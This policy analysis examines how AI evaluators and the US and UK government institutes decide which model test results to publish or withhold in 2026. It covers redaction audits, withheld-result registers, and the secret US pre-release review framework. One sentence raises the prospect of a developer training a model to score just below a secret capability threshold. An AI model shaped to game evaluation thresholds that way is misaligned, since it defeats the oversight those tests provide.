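| The tested model differs from the released one | Version numbers and the dates of changes | The developer fixed a fault before launch |

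The check on redactions needs the most care. Suppose there are 40 reports about a developer, and it removed success rates from 9 of the 12 unfavourable ones (75%) and 5 of the 28 favourable ones (18%). If it had chosen the 14 reports at random, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about once in 1,000 times. Hazard is a poor explanation for the gap because a success rate seldom helps an attacker, so the auditor should ask for the reason in each of the nine cases.

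With fewer reports, the same pattern is only weak evidence. If a developer has two good reports and two bad ones, and removes success rates from two reports chosen at random, there is a one-in-six chance that both will be the bad ones. The auditor then has to read and judge each redacted passage individually.

Marketing is the easiest sign for an outsider to spot. A company that advertises a score has already decided the score is safe to publish, so it can't plausibly claim that revealing how many attempts it made would be dangerous.

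### When the log gives something away

A log can itself leak facts useful to both competitors and criminals. An entry such as "virology score of company A's unreleased model, withheld because it would help attackers" reveals that the model exists, that it is probably good at virology and that its weaknesses may be worth looking for.

Publishing totals instead of individual entries reduces the risk. An evaluator might report that it finished 40 tests in six months, published 34 results, delayed 4 until launch and withheld 2 as hazardous. Readers would learn that it held back 15% of its results, and could compare that share with earlier reports to see whether it was rising, without learning which models were involved.

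Totals hide individual results only if the groups are large enough. Those 40 tests might cover four developers and five subjects, an average of two tests per combination. A table broken down by both would nearly identify the withheld results. Combining the developers leaves about eight tests per subject, which is safer, though a subject with only one test would still need to be merged with another. The evaluator should also publish on fixed dates. If it updated the total the day after a well-known model finished testing, readers could guess which result it had just withheld.

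The register can undo this protection. If it names all 40 tests, a reader can cross off the 34 published results and see which six are missing. For unreleased models, the evaluator should publish only an entry number and a cryptographic commitment at first, and reveal the name at launch. Models already on sale can have named entries from the start because their existence is public. A standard description of the withheld material needn't reveal what the test found.

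An aggregate count of two hazardous results doesn't show whether both came from the same developer or whether either was really hazardous, so the independent reviewer should see every entry in full. It should also publish how many restrictions it upheld and how many it overturned. If a model never launches, its entry should still become public after a fixed period, such as 12 months, unless the reviewer finds that naming the model would still do harm. Otherwise a developer could keep a bad result out of the named log for ever by cancelling the model.

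## How the United States and the United Kingdom handled government results in 2026

Government institutes face the same decisions as private evaluators, but they have more secrets to protect and a stronger duty to explain themselves. In 2026 the UK's AISI kept publishing results on advanced models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), largely stopped publishing them in June, reportedly because White House officials told it to. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards institute in the Commerce Department, and often tests models before release.

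News coverage of the US approach tends to blend the results of CAISI's tests, the government's framework for reviewing models before release, and its agreements with the companies. The evidence about each differs in quality, and a good reason to keep one secret may not apply to the others.

### From the May agreements to the June halt

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security testing before release. By the afternoon of 11 May the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

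The removal doesn't show that the agreements ended. It also hid less than it might seem. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models but didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. Officials could therefore stop publishing results without breaking those agreements.

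On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The head of the National Security Agency makes that decision, and officials can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

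The other was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't classify this framework or mention CAISI, and it rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence.

About a week later, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The article also reported that White House officials had ordered the removal of the May announcement. Both claims come from unnamed people. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross on the record, but her quoted comments didn't address either instruction.

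If the report is accurate, the halt went further than the order required. The order classifies the measurement of cyber capabilities, but CAISI also published broader comparisons. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes one from shortly before the halt. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American ones. Officials and buyers can use that finding, but it is hard to see how it would help an attacker.

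The halt also had at least one exception. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on NIST's website. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come out on 16 July, and its downloadable files were due by 27 July. Officials may have allowed the report because secrecy has little value when anyone will soon be able to run the model, or because a report on a Chinese model can't embarrass an American company. One exception isn't enough to tell which reason mattered. NIST was also still working on evaluation, and it announced a separate testing platform on 27 July, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

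### The framework that nobody outside could read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said the framework had met its deadline but declined to describe it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft.

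Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees, again based on unnamed sources, and says it was unclear whether the text was final.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the review, it would limit employees' access to the model and require high-security storage and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

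If those accounts are right, a small developer would struggle to work out whether its model is covered even after reading the document. Developers who haven't seen it can't tell what they would be agreeing to.

### Sixty pages, all withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four federal bodies for the framework and related records on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework, the terms of participation, the identities of the participants and the criteria for access to models, but not for the classified benchmarks, which it treats as separate from the framework. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, presents the case for the nonprofit and argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products.

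On paper that goes too far, because the framework is voluntary. But the government could also apply pressure through export controls. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic, which led to a worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the complaint, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. After this, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

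In September the two sides reached an agreement on the request, and the nonprofit narrowed it to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government nevertheless declined to produce key documents. The fullest account of its letter of 30 October is in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

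| Records | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; internal deliberation or legal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

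The first reason given for withholding the framework seems to conflict with what the White House official told reporters in August. The Freedom of Information Act's national-security exemption protects only properly classified information. Either somebody classified some or all of the framework after that conversation, the official was wrong, or the exemption doesn't apply.

The government has a better argument for withholding the messages about partners. It said the names came from customer lists that developers had supplied in confidence. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would also help anyone who wanted to steal the model.

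None of the 30 records is described as a test result, so the lawsuit could succeed completely without revealing what CAISI found about any model.

| | What outsiders would learn | Secrecy under the June order | Could the lawsuit release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | What a model can do | Cyber benchmarking is classified, but officials can share assessments | No |
| Framework | Which models the government reviews, and how | Not classified by the order | Yes |
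| Agreements with companies | What a developer lets the government test and disclose | The framework should set confidentiality terms | Only in part, because the narrowed request doesn't cover the May testing agreements |

### The renamed centre

By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed a September order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

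The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes a small centre with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Congress had been asking since August why it stopped. Two unnamed former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, so this reporting arrangement is less certain than the halt in publishing.

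According to reports in June, the halt was originally meant to give the government time to implement the order. The 60-day deadline passed on 1 August, and the White House said it had finished the framework on time. Three months later the centre had still published nothing, a common problem with holds that have no end date.

Little seems to have changed since, and no court appears to have ruled on the withheld records by early December. The midterm elections may matter more. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't apply to Congress, though the administration could still resist a subpoena by claiming executive privilege.

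### What AISI published and what it kept back

AISI published headline results on some of the same companies' models. Its April and May reports on Claude Mythos alerted defenders to an ability that most attackers couldn't yet buy. It published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July and the Zero Energy result for the two Astra models on 1 December.

The Zero Energy result came out 18 days after AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and by then the model was already on sale. An earlier warning would have been better, but AISI did disclose the router fault and the absence of defenders, which an institute that wanted only to impress or frighten people would have had good reason to leave out.

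AISI withheld its full testing methodology and the command sequences that would help someone repeat an attack. It doesn't appear to publish a register of every test it runs, so a reader who sees several worrying cyber results can't tell how many others it withheld, or whether a developer objected to any of them. AISI also depends on voluntary access, and September's reports about Anthropic and OpenAI showed how easily it could lose its supply of results.

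### The case for withholding

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluations need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* (2026). This argument is strong for some material. A government test may use secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work or of weak points in American networks. Publishing the tasks would reveal that knowledge, and publishing a detailed list of which tasks a model failed sometimes would too.

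Another reason to limit publication is that developers who dislike what the government publishes can stop handing over unreleased models. The June order therefore makes access subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

Officials might also say that defenders need fixes more than evaluation scores. The order directs agencies to give hospitals, banks and utilities better security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. If it works well, a rural hospital could receive a patch without knowing which model found the flaw.

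These arguments justify much less secrecy than the government has imposed. None of them is a reason to stop CAISI from publishing a general comparison like the one on DeepSeek, or to keep the definition of a covered model from the public. Officials can share the threshold with developers, so hiding it from the public may not stop a developer from training a model to score just below it.

### Objections from opposite sides

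People who disagree about how much to regulate AI have made similar complaints about the framework. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) was written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is generally wary of regulation. Londoño accepts that officials should withhold details that could help a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide definitions or criteria. Without them, nobody can tell whether a model was approved because it was safe or because its developer had friends in government, and a company whose model was blocked couldn't tell whether the reason was safety or a lack of such friends.

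Londoño also calls public trust the most basic aim of any evaluation regime. That is a good argument for publishing results, but public trust isn't one of the order's aims, which concern security, innovation and intellectual property. A government could pursue all of these while most people distrusted its tests.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence should be explained in public. He worries that letting developers police their own models weakens independent checks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to rules that are both secret and voluntary. Under such rules, outsiders can't see whether a company has declined to take part, so public opinion can't take the place of a legal duty.

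Protect Democracy points out that evaluators studying July's attack on Hugging Face can't know whether the government already tests for that kind of failure. They may spend months building a test that CAISI already has, or not build one because they wrongly assume CAISI has it. CAISI could solve most of this problem by publishing a list of the risks its tests cover, which wouldn't reveal any of the tasks.

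The companies' position is more mixed. OpenAI publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that the company had also lobbied officials to preserve the centre's power. But a company can support a testing body without wanting it to publish unflattering results about its own models. Companies that weren't invited to the August meeting have the simpler complaint that only their larger rivals know the rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow down new products.

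Some people argue, according to the Associated Press, that the centre's move towards the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. That could improve the tests, but the administration wants American companies to win, and the move would also give it more influence over what the testers say about them.

### How far the comparison goes

AISI did fairly well by its own aims. It has described its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of advanced AI. It could have done that through private briefings alone, but publishing also gave the NCSC evidence to cite when it told thousands of organisations to patch faster. The American order's main aims were to strengthen defences and protect intellectual property. Secrecy plausibly helped protect intellectual property, but outsiders can't judge whether defences improved, because the government has published so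 little about who received early access, what they learned or what they fixed.

This doesn't show that Britain's approach would have worked in America. CAISI, the American centre, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. It also lost two directors in 2026. The first left within days of his appointment, and the second resigned after a few months. A bigger, steadier CAISI might have published more even under the same White House, and the existing one might have published less even if nobody had told it to.

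The two bodies also have different jobs and political risks. CAISI is part of a department that promotes American business, and most of the leading developers are American, so a damaging report on one of them is politically riskier for an American official than for a British one. Both institutes rely on developers to give them access voluntarily. The terms of that access aren't public, but they may explain some of the difference in what the institutes publish.

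Nobody appears to have measured whether either policy affected misuse. Measuring this would be difficult because published results are available in every country. An American hospital can act on AISI's warnings, and criminals anywhere can read them. If attacks using AI rose faster in one country than in the other, that would be very little evidence about which government had the right publication policy.
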